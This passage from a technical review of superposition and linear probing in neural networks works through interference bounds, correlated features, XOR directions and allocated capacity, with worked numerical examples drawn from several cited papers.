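The formula in Vompa's Lemma 1 also divides by (1 − α)², where α is the share of the permitted error reserved for noise. With almost no noise, α is close to zero. In that case, with 10 of a million features active, a permitted error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01, the formula gives 80 × ln(200,000,000), or about 1,530 dimensions. Reserving half of the permitted error for noise would raise this to about 6,100.

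The table compares this with the number of dimensions the coin-toss construction needs to cover every input, also with a 1% chance that the random draw fails.

| Active features (k) | Total features (m) | Enough for every input | Enough for one fixed set of active features, with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 25,800 | 1,530 |
| 10 | 1 billion | 36,800 | 2,080 |
| 20 | 1 million | 103,000 | 3,060 |

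Multiplying the number of features by a thousand raises the number of dimensions needed by less than half in either column. Doubling the number of active features quadruples the number of dimensions needed to cover every input, but only doubles the figure in the other column. Both columns give sufficient numbers of dimensions, not minimum ones. In the first row, the bell-curve approximation lowers the right-hand figure from 1,530 to about 1,310.

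Vompa's simulations, described earlier, tested that approximation. He varied the permitted error from 0.1 to 0.9 and compared only settings with at least 100 failures in 40,000 trials, so the lowest failure rate he could check was 0.25%. Drawing the vectors from other distributions gave similar results. He simulated up to 4,096 features, so a million is far outside the range he tested.

In Lemma 1, the directions are random, whereas a trained network has fixed directions and receives varying inputs. If each set of active features fails for 1% of random draws of the directions, then the average draw fails on 1% of inputs, though an unlucky draw could fail on many more. Ivanitskiy and colleagues instead fix the directions, make each feature active independently with the same probability, and ask when a linear readout with a bias and a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) identifies exactly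 which features are active. If the directions are evenly spread and no two overlap much, the readout works with high probability for up to order d/log m active features on average. If it must work for every input, the limit drops to order √d.

Consider again a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a million random directions and a threshold of one half. The number of active features the layer can tolerate depends heavily on what counts as success:

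| Requirement | Active features allowed |
|---|---|
| One probe is right on every input | about 7 |
| All million probes are right on the same input, with 99% probability | at least 26 |
| One probe has a balanced accuracy of 99.9% | about 100 |

The limit of 7 comes from the largest overlaps. Among a million random vectors, the eight that overlap most with a given probe have overlaps of about 0.07 each. These add up to more than 0.5, so an input on which exactly those eight features are active causes a false alarm. If each feature is active independently on 0.01% of inputs, all eight are active on about one input in 10³², which is too rare to affect accuracy in any test.

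Average probe accuracy therefore depends on typical interference, and the k² bound is of little use for predicting that accuracy. Shi and colleagues likewise caution that average accuracy under a particular distribution of features can behave differently from the uniform guarantee. The worst case matters when the inputs are not a random sample, for instance if someone searches for texts that mislead a probe. It also matters if the features that overlap with the probe tend to occur together.

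### How evenly interference falls on features

All these guarantees treat features alike, but in a trained network some may suffer much more interference than others. Borobia and colleagues measure this with a quantity called leverage. For feature i it is

hᵢ = aᵢᵀ(Σⱼ aⱼaⱼᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ

where the sum runs over all features, including i. Leverage lies between 0 and 1. Among all probes that output 1 for feature i alone, the one with the least interference still has squared overlaps with the other features that add up to

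1/hᵢ − 1

A linear probe can read a feature with leverage 1 without interference. In the pentagon, each feature has leverage 2/5, so the squared overlaps add up to 1.5, as found before.

The leverages of all features add up to d, so if one feature has more, the others together have less. Total interference is lowest when all leverages equal d/m. Borobia and colleagues call unevenness around this value leverage dispersion, and they prove that it accounts exactly for any interference above the minimum. Random vectors come very close to the minimum, with total interference between 1.0000 and 1.0005 times as high in seven sets, so being near it is not evidence that training has found an efficient arrangement.

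They then examined 40 matrices of directions from released models: 24 from sparse autoencoders trained on language models, and 16 weight matrices from inside a language model. All 40 had more interference than random vectors of the same number and dimension, ranging from 1.0055 to 1.2018 times the minimum. The highest value came from a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba. For all 40, the number of active features at which some feature is certain to be unreadable in the worst case was 4 to 40 lower than for random vectors.

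Training an autoencoder could produce uneven leverage regardless of what the model has learned. To check this, Borobia and colleagues compared two sets of autoencoders for the small language model SmolLM2-135M, one trained on the finished model and the other on a copy with random weights. The random copy's autoencoders scored near the minimum, from 1.0038 to 1.0065, and lower than the finished model's in all ten layers compared. The unevenness therefore seems to come from what the model has learned, though the evidence is from a single pair of models.

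The effect on an average probe is modest. If all features are equally active, a 20% excess in squared overlaps raises the standard deviation of the interference by less than 10%. The effect can be larger for individual features. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, a feature with half the average leverage has about twice the interference variance. Its probe's accuracy is therefore 98.8% instead of 99.9% with 100 active features, and 87.1% instead of 94.5% with 400.

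Borobia and colleagues made these measurements from the directions alone, without collecting activations, so they could not test whether the features with low leverage are the rarely active ones. An autoencoder's directions may also differ from the features the model uses. Directions that never become active still affect the leverage of all the others.

### Facts as sums of attribute vectors

A language model that stores facts has a similar capacity problem. It may need to produce a person's birthplace, occupation or native language from the same name. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) study this with N subjects and R relations. Each relation randomly assigns every subject a different attribute, so the N × R facts have no pattern that would make them easier to store.

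They prove that a one-layer transformer, the type of network used for language models, can answer all the questions if its embeddings have on the order of R log N dimensions. An embedding is the vector the network assigns to a subject, and here it is a sum of R attribute vectors, one for each relation. A small block of neurons then picks out the vector for the relation in question. R of the N × R possible features are active, and the requirement has the same form as k log m above.

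Trained networks behaved as the theory predicts. With 4,096 subjects, 128-dimensional embeddings were enough to learn every fact for up to 16 relations, or 65,536 facts. Ravfogel and colleagues also varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768 with eight relations. The smallest embedding dimension that gave 95% accuracy grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of subjects.

They then tested whether the embeddings contained the attributes. For each relation they fitted a linear map from subject embeddings to attribute embeddings and applied it to subjects left out of the fitting. The map was nearly perfect wherever the network had enough dimensions. They also froze the rest of the network and built subject embeddings for newly invented facts. The network answered many questions about these facts correctly without more training, so its neurons had learned a general way to select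 an attribute and had not just memorised the original pairs.

A control experiment kept the subject embeddings fixed at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the network. These networks also learned all the facts, although for 16 relations they needed 512 dimensions instead of 128. The linear maps did no better than chance on the embeddings, because the embeddings were still random and the networks had stored the facts in their other weights.

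When a network has too few dimensions, its errors look like interference. Ravfogel and colleagues trained networks with 16 relations and only 24, 32 or 48 dimensions. Between 78% and 84% of the errors were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation, such as a person's native language instead of their birthplace. The rate expected by chance was 0.37%.

For real facts, they fitted linear maps on five pretrained language models with roughly half a billion to 14 billion parameters. Each map took the activation at the last token of the subject's name and predicted the vector the model uses to output the first token of the answer. They measured success by the mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score of 1 when the correct answer ranks first, ½ when it ranks second, and so on. At the best layer, the average over the models was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56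 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films. The maps worked best about 50% to 80% of the way through the network. For people, the score on the input embeddings was only 0.44.

Linear probes can thus read many attributes from pretrained models, but the experiment doesn't establish that these models store facts as sums, as the small networks do. Ravfogel and colleagues call the evidence from pretrained models correlational. Their theory also leaves out how often each fact occurs in the training data, so it makes no prediction about facts about rare entities.

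### What a failed linear probe shows

If even the best possible linear probe fails on a layer, the feature isn't linearly accessible there for the inputs tested. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, adds a bias and applies an activation function. If that function preserves order, the argument of Garg and colleagues implies that a single neuron can't reliably detect the feature either. Several neurons together, or several layers, might still detect it.

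The information may be present in a form that only a nonlinear method can read, like the amounts of red and green in the colour example. Vompa found signs of this in CLIP, an image model. He compared a sparse autoencoder that reads all its features in one step with one that finds them one at a time, subtracting each from the activations before looking for the next. Both used at most 32 features per input. The one-step version explained 70.0% of the variance in the activations, and the step-by-step version explained 76.2%. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the two were practically equal at 99.9%, but replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's output harmed the model's predictions less than half as much with the step-by-step version. The autoencoders learned these features themselves, so the result doesn't show how much a probe for a particular named property would gain.

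A probe can also fail because it is applied to the wrong part of the network. In the control experiment with frozen embeddings, it failed on the subject's embedding although the network answered every question, and in the pretrained models it did better in the middle layers than at the input. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated their test of three pretrained models on T-REx, a collection of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and kept only the facts for which the model had the right answer among its top three predictions. The linear maps ranked the correct answer first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The maps therefore missed nearly half of these facts, partly because they were allowed only one guess while the models were allowed three.

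A layer lacks a piece of information only if no decoder could recover it, as in the colour example, where black and white produce the same activations. A linear probe that scores at chance doesn't show this, because linear probes also score at chance on some properties that a nonlinear decoder could read perfectly.

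## When features that occur together help or mislead a probe

Features in real text seldom vary independently, although the variance formula assumed they do. A passage that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December. If the two representation vectors overlap, a probe for "Christmas" also picks up some "December", and that interference is evidence that Christmas is present. The interference becomes misleading when the usual association doesn't hold. A text about Christmas in July lacks the December signal that normally raises the probe's score, while a text about December tax deadlines raises the score even though Christmas is absent.

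### Two features with overlapping vectors

Let q₁ be the share of inputs with feature i on which feature j is also active, and q₀ the same share among inputs without feature i. The gap between the probe's average outputs for the two groups is then

⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩(q₁ − q₀)

If the features are independent, q₁ equals q₀ and feature j adds only noise. If they tend to occur together, a positive overlap widens the gap and a negative one narrows it. If they tend to exclude each other, these effects reverse.

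This example reuses the earlier vectors, (1, 0) for "Christmas" and (0.6, 0.8) for "December". Everything else in the activations adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. Half the texts mention Christmas. In the usual texts, December appears in 90% of those that mention Christmas and 10% of those that don't. For a probe along the "Christmas" vector, the gap is 1 + 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.48, compared with 1 if the features were independent. The table gives the accuracy of four probes on the usual texts, on texts where December appears half the time regardless of Christmas, and on texts that mention exactly one of the two.

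| Probe vector | Usual texts | Independent features | Only one of the two present |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), along the "Christmas" vector | 91.6% | 80.0% | 65.5% |
| (1, 0.27), fitted to the usual texts | 92.1% | 76.5% | 56.9% |
| (1, −0.29), fitted to independent features | 88.7% | 81.7% | 72.9% |
| (1, −0.75), perpendicular to "December" | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |

The fitted probes come from linear discriminant analysis. Fitting turns the probe away from the competitor when the features are independent, as before, but towards it when they are correlated, because the difference between the two groups' average activations then includes 0.8 times the "December" vector. With correlated features, the fitted probe is half a percentage point more accurate than a probe along the "Christmas" vector on the usual texts, but almost nine points less accurate on the unusual combinations. Those combinations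 make up a tenth of the usual texts but account for more than half of the fitted probe's errors there.

The only probe that isolates "Christmas" has the lowest accuracy on the usual texts, 13 points below the probe fitted to them. Someone who chose a probe by its score on a random sample would therefore reject the one that separates the features.

### Word statistics compressed into fewer dimensions

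*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* studies this effect using the correlations in real text. It takes the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common function words. For each block of 20 lines or paragraphs, it records which of these words occur, ignoring their order and number. The paper trains an autoencoder on about 1.6 million of these records, called bags of words, to compress each one into m numbers and then reconstruct it. The experimenters know the true value of every feature, which they would not in a language model.

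The autoencoder uses the same vector wᵢ to store word i and to read it back. Its output for that word is

‖wᵢ‖²zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩zⱼ + a constant

with negative totals set to zero. As in a probe's output, the first term is the signal and the sum is interference.

One way to keep the reconstruction accurate is to filter out the interference. Each word gets a vector of length close to 1, and a negative constant pushes small amounts of interference below zero, where the final step removes them. The other way is to arrange the vectors so that the interference reinforces the signal, which the paper calls constructive interference.

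In the simplest case, two words that always occur together share a single dimension. If both have the value 1/√2 along it, each word's signal is ½ and interference from its partner adds another ½, so the outputs are 1 when the words are present and 0 when they are absent. But if one of the words appears alone, both outputs are ½, and the activation is the same whichever word it was.

The same calculation applies to many features when their covariance matrix has low rank, meaning they vary along far fewer directions than there are features. If the rank is at most m, the best linear autoencoder reconstructs every feature perfectly, and after subtracting the averages, the interference in the output for word i is exactly (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)zᵢ. The covariance of real text is only approximately low-rank, so some harmful interference remains, though the final step can filter out part of it. According to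 the paper, the interference will align less well with the signal on test samples whose correlations differ from those in training.

Weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours constructive interference. Filtering needs vectors of about length 1, so their squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. In the low-rank solution, which uses constructive interference, the squared lengths add up to only m, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the totals are roughly 10,000 for filtering and 1,000 for the low-rank solution. In the experiments, words with related meanings clustered together when m was 200 and less so when it was 800, but adding weight decay brought the clusters back.

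The number of dimensions also matters. In a smaller test, the correlations among 12 features formed a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the trained vectors also formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, whose interference the final step could remove. With 12, they were perpendicular.

### How much context contributes

In the autoencoder trained on Wikipedia text, the vectors for the months overlapped, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, meaning that its reconstruction explained 98% of their variance. The word "December" raised the output for "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months nearly cancelled, so a text that listed every month didn't produce a false positive for "Christmas".

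The paper measures how context affects reconstruction by comparing how well each word is reconstructed in real records and in an artificial record that contains only that word. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had an R² above 0.5 in real records, but close to zero when each word appeared alone. When "Christmas" appeared alone, the output was 0.2 instead of the correct value of 1. For both "Beatles" and "Christmas", the real context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation records that contained the word.

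The negative constant prevents false positives when a word is absent but the words that usually occur with it are present. It also lowers the output when the word appears in an unusual context. The unit "mbar" is an extreme case. Words such as "barometric" helped to reconstruct it in every validation record where it occurred, and the autoencoder could not reconstruct it in an unusual context.

When features are independent, having more of them active adds noise, but correlation can also reverse this effect. When the experimenters used longer blocks of text, more words were active per record, yet a linear probe could reproduce a larger share of the autoencoder's output. Longer blocks made co-occurrence more regular, so fewer directions accounted for 95% of the variance. However, the experiment compared the probe with the autoencoder's output, not with the words actually present.

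Frequent words were easier to recover with a linear decoder. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words could be recovered linearly with an R² of at least 0.5, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that threshold. The difference can't be attributed to frequency alone, because the words also differ in how predictable they are from the words they occur with and in how much space the autoencoder gives them.

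A word's vector can be well placed even when the word is read inaccurately. Words with an R² below 0.3 still formed sensible clusters, such as medical terms and astronomical terms. A probe for one of these words could score well by detecting its subject area. The autoencoder is much simpler than a language model, but similar clusters, and a circle of months, also formed in the paper's small transformer, which was trained to report which words had already appeared in a text.

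### Testing on withheld combinations

Withholding some feature combinations from a probe's training data directly tests whether the probe depends on features that occur with its target. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* does this with synthetic features. In its smallest example, the training data pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, and the test data pair feature 1 with feature 3. The probe predicts whether the value of feature 1 is above one half. In training, feature 1 always occurs with feature 2 and never with feature 3, so a probe can rely partly on whether those other features are present.

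In larger versions of the experiment, with up to 500 features, linear probes reached about 83% accuracy on the withheld combinations. A nonlinear method that was given the true representation vectors, and inferred the active features separately for each input, reached about 97%, so the activations contained nearly all the information the task required. A similar method that learned the vectors from data reached 92%, but it was less accurate than the linear probe when there were many more features.

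*Stop Probing, Start Coding* found only a tiny difference between the two approaches on eight ordinary text classification tasks, using activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The method with learned vectors averaged 95.8% and the linear probe 95.6%. The training and test texts in these tasks come from the same distribution, and the paper notes that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. The loss on such combinations is therefore still unmeasured for probes on language models.

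### Predicting which combinations a language model gets wrong

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, looked at the model's own answers instead. They asked if the angle between two concept vectors predicts whether Meta's open model Llama-3.2-3B can use the concepts together. Their score for a pair of concepts rises with the absolute cosine of that angle, so it is lowest when the vectors are perpendicular. They computed the score without running the model on a question that combines the two concepts.

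Lu and colleagues first used two-step questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born. One vector came from the model's activations when asked who wrote the book, and the other from its activations when asked when George Orwell was born. They kept only cases where the model answered both separate questions correctly, so a wrong answer to the combined question pointed to a failure to combine the steps.

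Among questions grouped by overlap score, average accuracy fell steeply as overlap rose, with a correlation of −0.855. For individual questions the correlation was −0.210, so overlap accounted for about 4% of the variation in whether an answer was correct. Grouping averages out the many other influences on each answer, so the grouped correlation shows the trend but overstates how well the score predicts a single failure.

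The result also depended on correcting for clusters of activations from the same type of question, which can dominate the angles. Lu and colleagues identified these clusters by inspecting plots and subtracted each cluster's average from its activations. Without this correction, the correlation for individual questions was +0.178, so more overlap went with more correct answers. Within single groups of questions, however, the expected relationship held even without the correction.

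The second test paired facts with ten languages. For each fact, the researchers took a vector from the English question, and for each language they derived a set of directions from 8,000 text samples. They then asked the model for the fact in that language. More overlap between the vector and the directions was associated with more errors in all ten languages, but the correlations for individual questions were again weak, from −0.081 in Chinese to −0.288 in Dutch.

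They also ranked the questions by overlap and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which here averages the share of real failures among the questions ranked as most likely to fail. A random ranking scores about the overall failure rate. Ranking by overlap scored 0.42 in Dutch, where the failure rate was 0.22, and 0.77 in Korean, where it was 0.71.

None of these figures is a probe accuracy. The model had to give exactly the right answer, and it may fail at this even when a probe could read both concepts from its activations. The language model results are also correlations, so something else might both bring two vectors closer together and make the question harder. Lu and colleagues did vary training directly, in small transformers taught to carry out commands such as "jump twice". Models trained on a larger share of the possible commands had concept vectors closer to perpendicular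 and handled new commands better.

Overlap helped to reconstruct "Christmas" but was associated with failure here. The two findings are compatible because overlap helps when concepts appear in their usual combination and hurts when they don't. A score based on absolute cosines cannot distinguish these cases, since it ignores the sign of the overlap and how often the concepts occur together. Lu and colleagues identify constructive interference as a gap in their account.

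### When a second feature never changes in training

A probe can also come to depend on a feature that is the same in all its training examples. Suppose someone trains a probe to recognise true statements about which country a city is in, and none of the statements contains the word "not". The model might represent whether the statement is true, and separately whether the city and the country belong together. These two properties always agree in the training data, but they always disagree once the word "not" appears. For example, "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" is true because Oslo and Venezuela don't belong together.

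The second property is the exclusive or (XOR) of "true" and "contains not", which holds when exactly one of the two does. For any features A and B, the XOR is the same as A when B is absent and the opposite of A when B is present. If a model has a direction for the XOR, training data without B don't distinguish it from the direction for A, so a probe may learn either one.

The size of the effect depends on how strongly the model represents each of them. Let A have strength s along one direction and the XOR strength t along a perpendicular one, with both coded as +1 or −1 and with equal noise in the two directions. The best probe for the training data weights each direction by its strength, so its output is

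s²A + t²(A XOR B)

This equals (s² + t²)A when B is absent and (s² − t²)A when B is present. If the strengths are equal, the second expression is zero and the probe's accuracy falls to chance when B is present. If the XOR is stronger, the probe is wrong more often than right in those cases.

If the XOR is only half as strong as A, most of the signal remains. With s = 1, t = ½ and noise of 0.5, the probe is 98.7% accurate when B is absent and 91.0% accurate when B is present. A probe that used only the direction for A would be 97.7% accurate in both cases, so it would be more reliable but one percentage point less accurate on the training data.

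Language models seem to represent some XORs that have no obvious use. In an informal experiment with Llama-2-13B, half of a set of statements about cities began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of two features, beginning with "Alice:" and containing "not". On a copy of the model with shuffled weights, probe accuracy was no higher than 75%. A probe can reach 75% just by detecting whether at least one of the two features is present, which gives the right answer for three of the four combinations.

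Interference during computation may explain why a linear probe can read A XOR B even if the model doesn't use the XOR. With features coded as 0 or 1, A XOR B equals A + B − 2AB, so a probe that can already read A and B needs only some direction that varies with the product AB. Such a direction exists if the model represents A slightly differently when B is active, for example because both features depend on some of the same neurons.

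If every pair of features had an equally strong XOR, a probe would need training data that vary in every feature the model represents. Several findings and arguments suggest that the problem is much smaller than that:

- The XOR was weak in the Llama-2-13B experiment. The two original features lay along the first and third directions of greatest variation, while their XOR showed up only from the sixth onwards.
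- A probe for truth trained only on statements that began with "Alice:" also worked on those that began with "Bob:". Transfer from statements without "not" to statements with it was less reliable, which fits the idea that a model has more use for some XORs than for others.
- An attempt to find a similar XOR in another model, with the sentiment of product reviews as one of the features, reached only about 75%.
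- No model has room for the XORs of all possible groups of its features. A linear probe can read all of them for n features only if there are at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. For 25 features that is about 5,800, more than the 5,120 dimensions of Llama-2-13B.

The failure is also familiar, since the target and the XOR are perfectly correlated in the training data. Adding examples with the second feature breaks that correlation. Experimenters can do this for features they have thought of, such as negation, but they can't vary every feature a model might represent.

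### Rare combinations of common features

The first premise of the argument for a frequency effect was that a linear readout of one feature also picks up other features active on the same input. That premise still holds when features are correlated, but it is less closely linked to probe accuracy, because interference from features that usually occur with the target feature can raise accuracy on ordinary data. A high score therefore doesn't show that the interference is small.

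A probe can also fail on a rare combination of common features. In the two-feature example, "Christmas" and "December" were each present in half of the texts, but only 5% of the texts mentioned Christmas without December. The fitted probe missed 43% of these, compared with 4% of the texts that mentioned both. Neither feature's firing rate would have predicted this, nor would the active count, which is lower when one of the two is missing.

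Balancing the positive rate doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves the mix of contexts among the positive examples unchanged. If a test set has 2,000 texts that mention Christmas and 2,000 that don't, and 2% of the first group are about Christmas in summer, a probe that misses all 40 of those summer texts loses only one percentage point of overall accuracy. The experimenter would have to collect more such texts and score them separately to reveal the failure.

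## Whether training gives rarely active features weaker directions

Premise 2 of the argument for a frequency effect was that training gives rarely active features shorter directions, or directions that overlap more with those of other features. The premise is about features that fire more rarely than others in the same network. Storing such a feature improves the output on fewer inputs, so giving it a long, distinct direction reduces the training loss less. Rarity has the opposite effect when all features share it, because few are then active on the same input and the network can store more of them with little interference. An experiment that changes all the firing rates together therefore can't test Premise 2.

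### A network trained to compress sparse features

The premise comes from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which include the pentagon described earlier. The input is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, fewer than n, by adding up the representation vectors of the active features, each multiplied by its feature's value. It then reads every feature with the same vector that stored it, adds a constant cᵢ, and sets negative results to zero:

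outputᵢ = ReLU(⟨aᵢ, x⟩ + cᵢ)

Training minimises the squared error between output and input, with the error on each feature weighted by its importance, Iᵢ. In a real network, a feature's importance would correspond to how much an error in that feature worsens the predictions.

In one experiment, a network had two dimensions in which to store five features, which differed in importance but had the same firing rate. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and gave the other three zero-length vectors. At a firing rate of 20%, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite vectors, and at 10% it stored all five as a pentagon. Lowering the shared firing rate therefore allowed the network to represent the least important features.

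Apart from the pentagon test, where one feature was rarer, the features within nearly all these networks fired equally often. Elhage and colleagues judged how well a network stored a feature by the length of the feature's vector and its overlaps with other features' vectors, without training a separate probe.

### What a network gains and loses by storing a rare feature

If two independent yes-or-no features again share one dimension and point in opposite directions, the activation is z₁ − z₂. The network makes errors only when both features are active, because the activation is then 0 and it outputs 0 for both. If the features are equally important and are active with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the average squared error is 2p₁p₂. The network could instead store only feature 1 and output the constant p₂ for feature 2, which gives an error of p₂(1 − p₂).

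| Firing rate of feature 1 | Firing rate of feature 2 | Error if the network drops feature 2 | Error if the features share the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |

Lowering both firing rates from 10% to 1% reduces the loss from dropping a feature by a factor of about nine and the loss from sharing by a factor of 100. The loss from sharing falls faster because, as Shi and colleagues show in their version of this example, the features fire together on a fraction of inputs equal to the square of the firing rate. Lowering only feature 2's rate reduces both losses by a similar factor, so the loss from sharing is still about one-fifth of the loss from dropping. In this example, then, a low firing rate is not a reason to drop a feature.

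Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, show that this holds more generally. If a network with m dimensions stores m independent, rarely active features at right angles, adding one more feature opposite an existing one always lowers the loss. Representing the new feature lowers the loss roughly in proportion to its firing rate, while interference raises it in proportion to the much smaller probability that both features fire at once.

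Opposite pairs can hold only 2m features, however. In m dimensions, at most 2m vectors can all have inner products of zero or less with one another. If the network stores more, some vectors overlap positively, and an active feature then raises the output for a feature that is silent. To see what this costs, take inputs with a single active feature of value 1. Elhage and colleagues derive the loss on such inputs for equal firing rates. With a separate rate pᵢ for each feature, it becomes

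Σᵢ pᵢIᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖aᵢ‖² + cᵢ))² + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼIᵢ ReLU(⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ + cᵢ)²

The first sum contains the errors on active features. Dropping feature i causes an error of about pᵢIᵢ, its firing rate times its importance, so storing it can reduce the error by at most about that much. The second sum contains the errors on silent features. The error on feature i while it is silent grows with the other features' firing rates but doesn't depend on its own. If feature i becomes rarer while the others stay the same, the gain from storing it shrinks but this error does not.

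A more negative constant cᵢ can remove small false readings of this kind. It also lowers the output when feature i is active, so the network has to make aᵢ longer to compensate.

In the pentagon test, four of the five features each fired on 5% of inputs. When the fifth fired about 2.5 times less often, the arrangement with the lowest loss changed from a pentagon to two opposite pairs, with the fifth vector at zero. The pairs cause no errors when only one of the four common features is active, so dropping the fifth feature helps those four however rarely it fires, while the loss from not representing it falls in proportion to its firing rate.

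The vector changed abruptly as the feature became rarer, rather than shrinking gradually to zero, because the best arrangement switched from one shape to another at the threshold. Training also tended to get stuck in whichever arrangement it reached first, so Elhage and colleagues fit each network several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. Near the threshold, luck in training may therefore matter as much as the firing rate.

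### Allocated capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much space a feature gets by its allocated capacity, the fraction of a dimension that the network in effect devotes to it:

Cᵢ = ⟨aᵢ, aᵢ⟩² / Σⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩²

The sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has capacity 1, a member of an opposite pair has ½ if the two vectors are equally long, and each feature in the pentagon has 2/5. A feature with a zero vector has capacity 0 by convention. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so once they reach that limit, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose it.

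When the loss is at its minimum, moving capacity from one feature to another can't reduce it. A little more capacity must then reduce the loss by the same amount, λ, for every feature that holds a fraction of a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than λ when the feature already has nearly all of one, and it gets nothing if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less than λ. Features get fractions when each further bit of capacity reduces the loss by less than the one before. If each bit reduces it by more, every feature gets either a full dimension or none.

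Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a small network that has to compute Σvᵢzᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. All features have the same distribution, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so their firing rates are equal and only their importance differs. The result depends on the kurtosis K, the average fourth power of a feature's value. For K above 3, the best allocation is

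Cᵢ = ((K − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2) / (K − 3)

with results below 0 replaced by 0 and results above 1 replaced by 1. A feature gets a full dimension if vᵢ is at least λ, and nothing if vᵢ is at most 2λ/(K − 1). If K is 3 or less, there are no fractions.

Sparse features have high kurtosis (K). If a feature is zero except on a share p of inputs, where it is equally likely to be +a or −a, K is 1/p. When features fire on 10% of inputs, a feature that gets a full dimension must be at least 4.5 times as important as one that gets no part of any dimension. When they fire on 1%, the minimum is almost 50 times. Making all features rarer therefore widens the range of importance in which features share dimensions.

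Scherlis and colleagues' thresholds apply only to features with identical distributions, so the solution doesn't directly cover features with different firing rates. However, Scherlis and colleagues describe a feature's capacity as depending on how much it matters to the loss, which combines its importance and sparsity. This agrees with the gain of pᵢIᵢ in the compression network.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, rewrite the capacity as

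Cᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖² / κᵢ

where κᵢ measures how crowded the feature's direction is. It is the sum of the squared lengths that all the vectors, including aᵢ, have along that direction. A feature can thus have low capacity because its vector is short or because other features crowd its direction.

Ivanov and colleagues also prove that when features in the toy model use all the available capacity, they divide into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces. In their example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. Each feature in the triangle has a capacity of 2/3 and each in the pair has ½, for a total of 3, the number of dimensions. A rare feature in this arrangement receives interference only from its own group, so a probe's accuracy on it depends on how often the other features in that group fire. The capacity calculation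 uses only the network's weights, not firing rates or probes.

### What low capacity means for a probe

Scherlis and colleagues note that capacity equals the squared correlation between a feature's value and a readout along its own vector. This holds if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. But a rare yes-or-no feature has a much smaller variance than a common one, so its squared correlation is lower even if its vector has the same length and overlaps.

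In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 100 other active features, the squared correlation is about 0.91 for a target feature active on half of all inputs and 0.04 for one active on 0.1%, but the AUC is over 0.9999 for both. Squared error averaged over all inputs, which toy networks are trained to minimise, can therefore make a rare feature look almost unreadable even when a probe would separate its positive and negative examples nearly perfectly.

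A feature can also lose capacity without any loss of probe accuracy. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, halving the length of the second vector changes the activation to z₁ − ½z₂. This lowers the capacity of feature 2 from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises that of feature 1 from 0.5 to 0.8. The table shows the activation for each combination of z₁ and z₂.

| Active features | Activation with equal lengths | Activation with a half-length second vector |
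|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 only | −1 | −0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 |

When the two vectors have equal lengths, a linear probe for either feature misses it when both are active. When feature 2's vector is half as long, a probe for feature 1 with a threshold of 0.25 is always right, and a probe for feature 2 makes the same errors as before. Any background noise would change this, because noise hides a signal of half the size more easily.

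### Dropping rare features or keeping them with more overlap

A feature that training drops altogether isn't necessarily a rare one. Guo and colleagues trained larger versions of the toy compression network of Elhage and colleagues, using 10,000 features with equal importance and equal firing rates, of which 50 were active on an average input. Narrow networks split the features into one group with vectors of ordinary length and another with vectors close to zero. Since the features were interchangeable, the split can only have come from chance differences in training.

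As the width increased, the networks stored more features, until at a critical width they stored them all. For E active features out of n, the critical width grows as

E · ln(n/E)

multiplied by a constant that depends on the distribution of the feature values. This expression is about 265 for 50 active features out of 10,000, and about 69 for 10. Lowering all the firing rates fivefold therefore lets a network almost four times narrower store every feature. Below the critical width the loss comes mostly from the dropped features, and above it from interference.

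Guo and colleagues then made the i-th most frequent feature fire at a rate proportional to 1/i^0.2, so the most frequent feature fired about six times as often as the rarest. As width increased, the networks stored the frequent features first and the rarest last. Storing all the features required a wider network than when the rates were equal.

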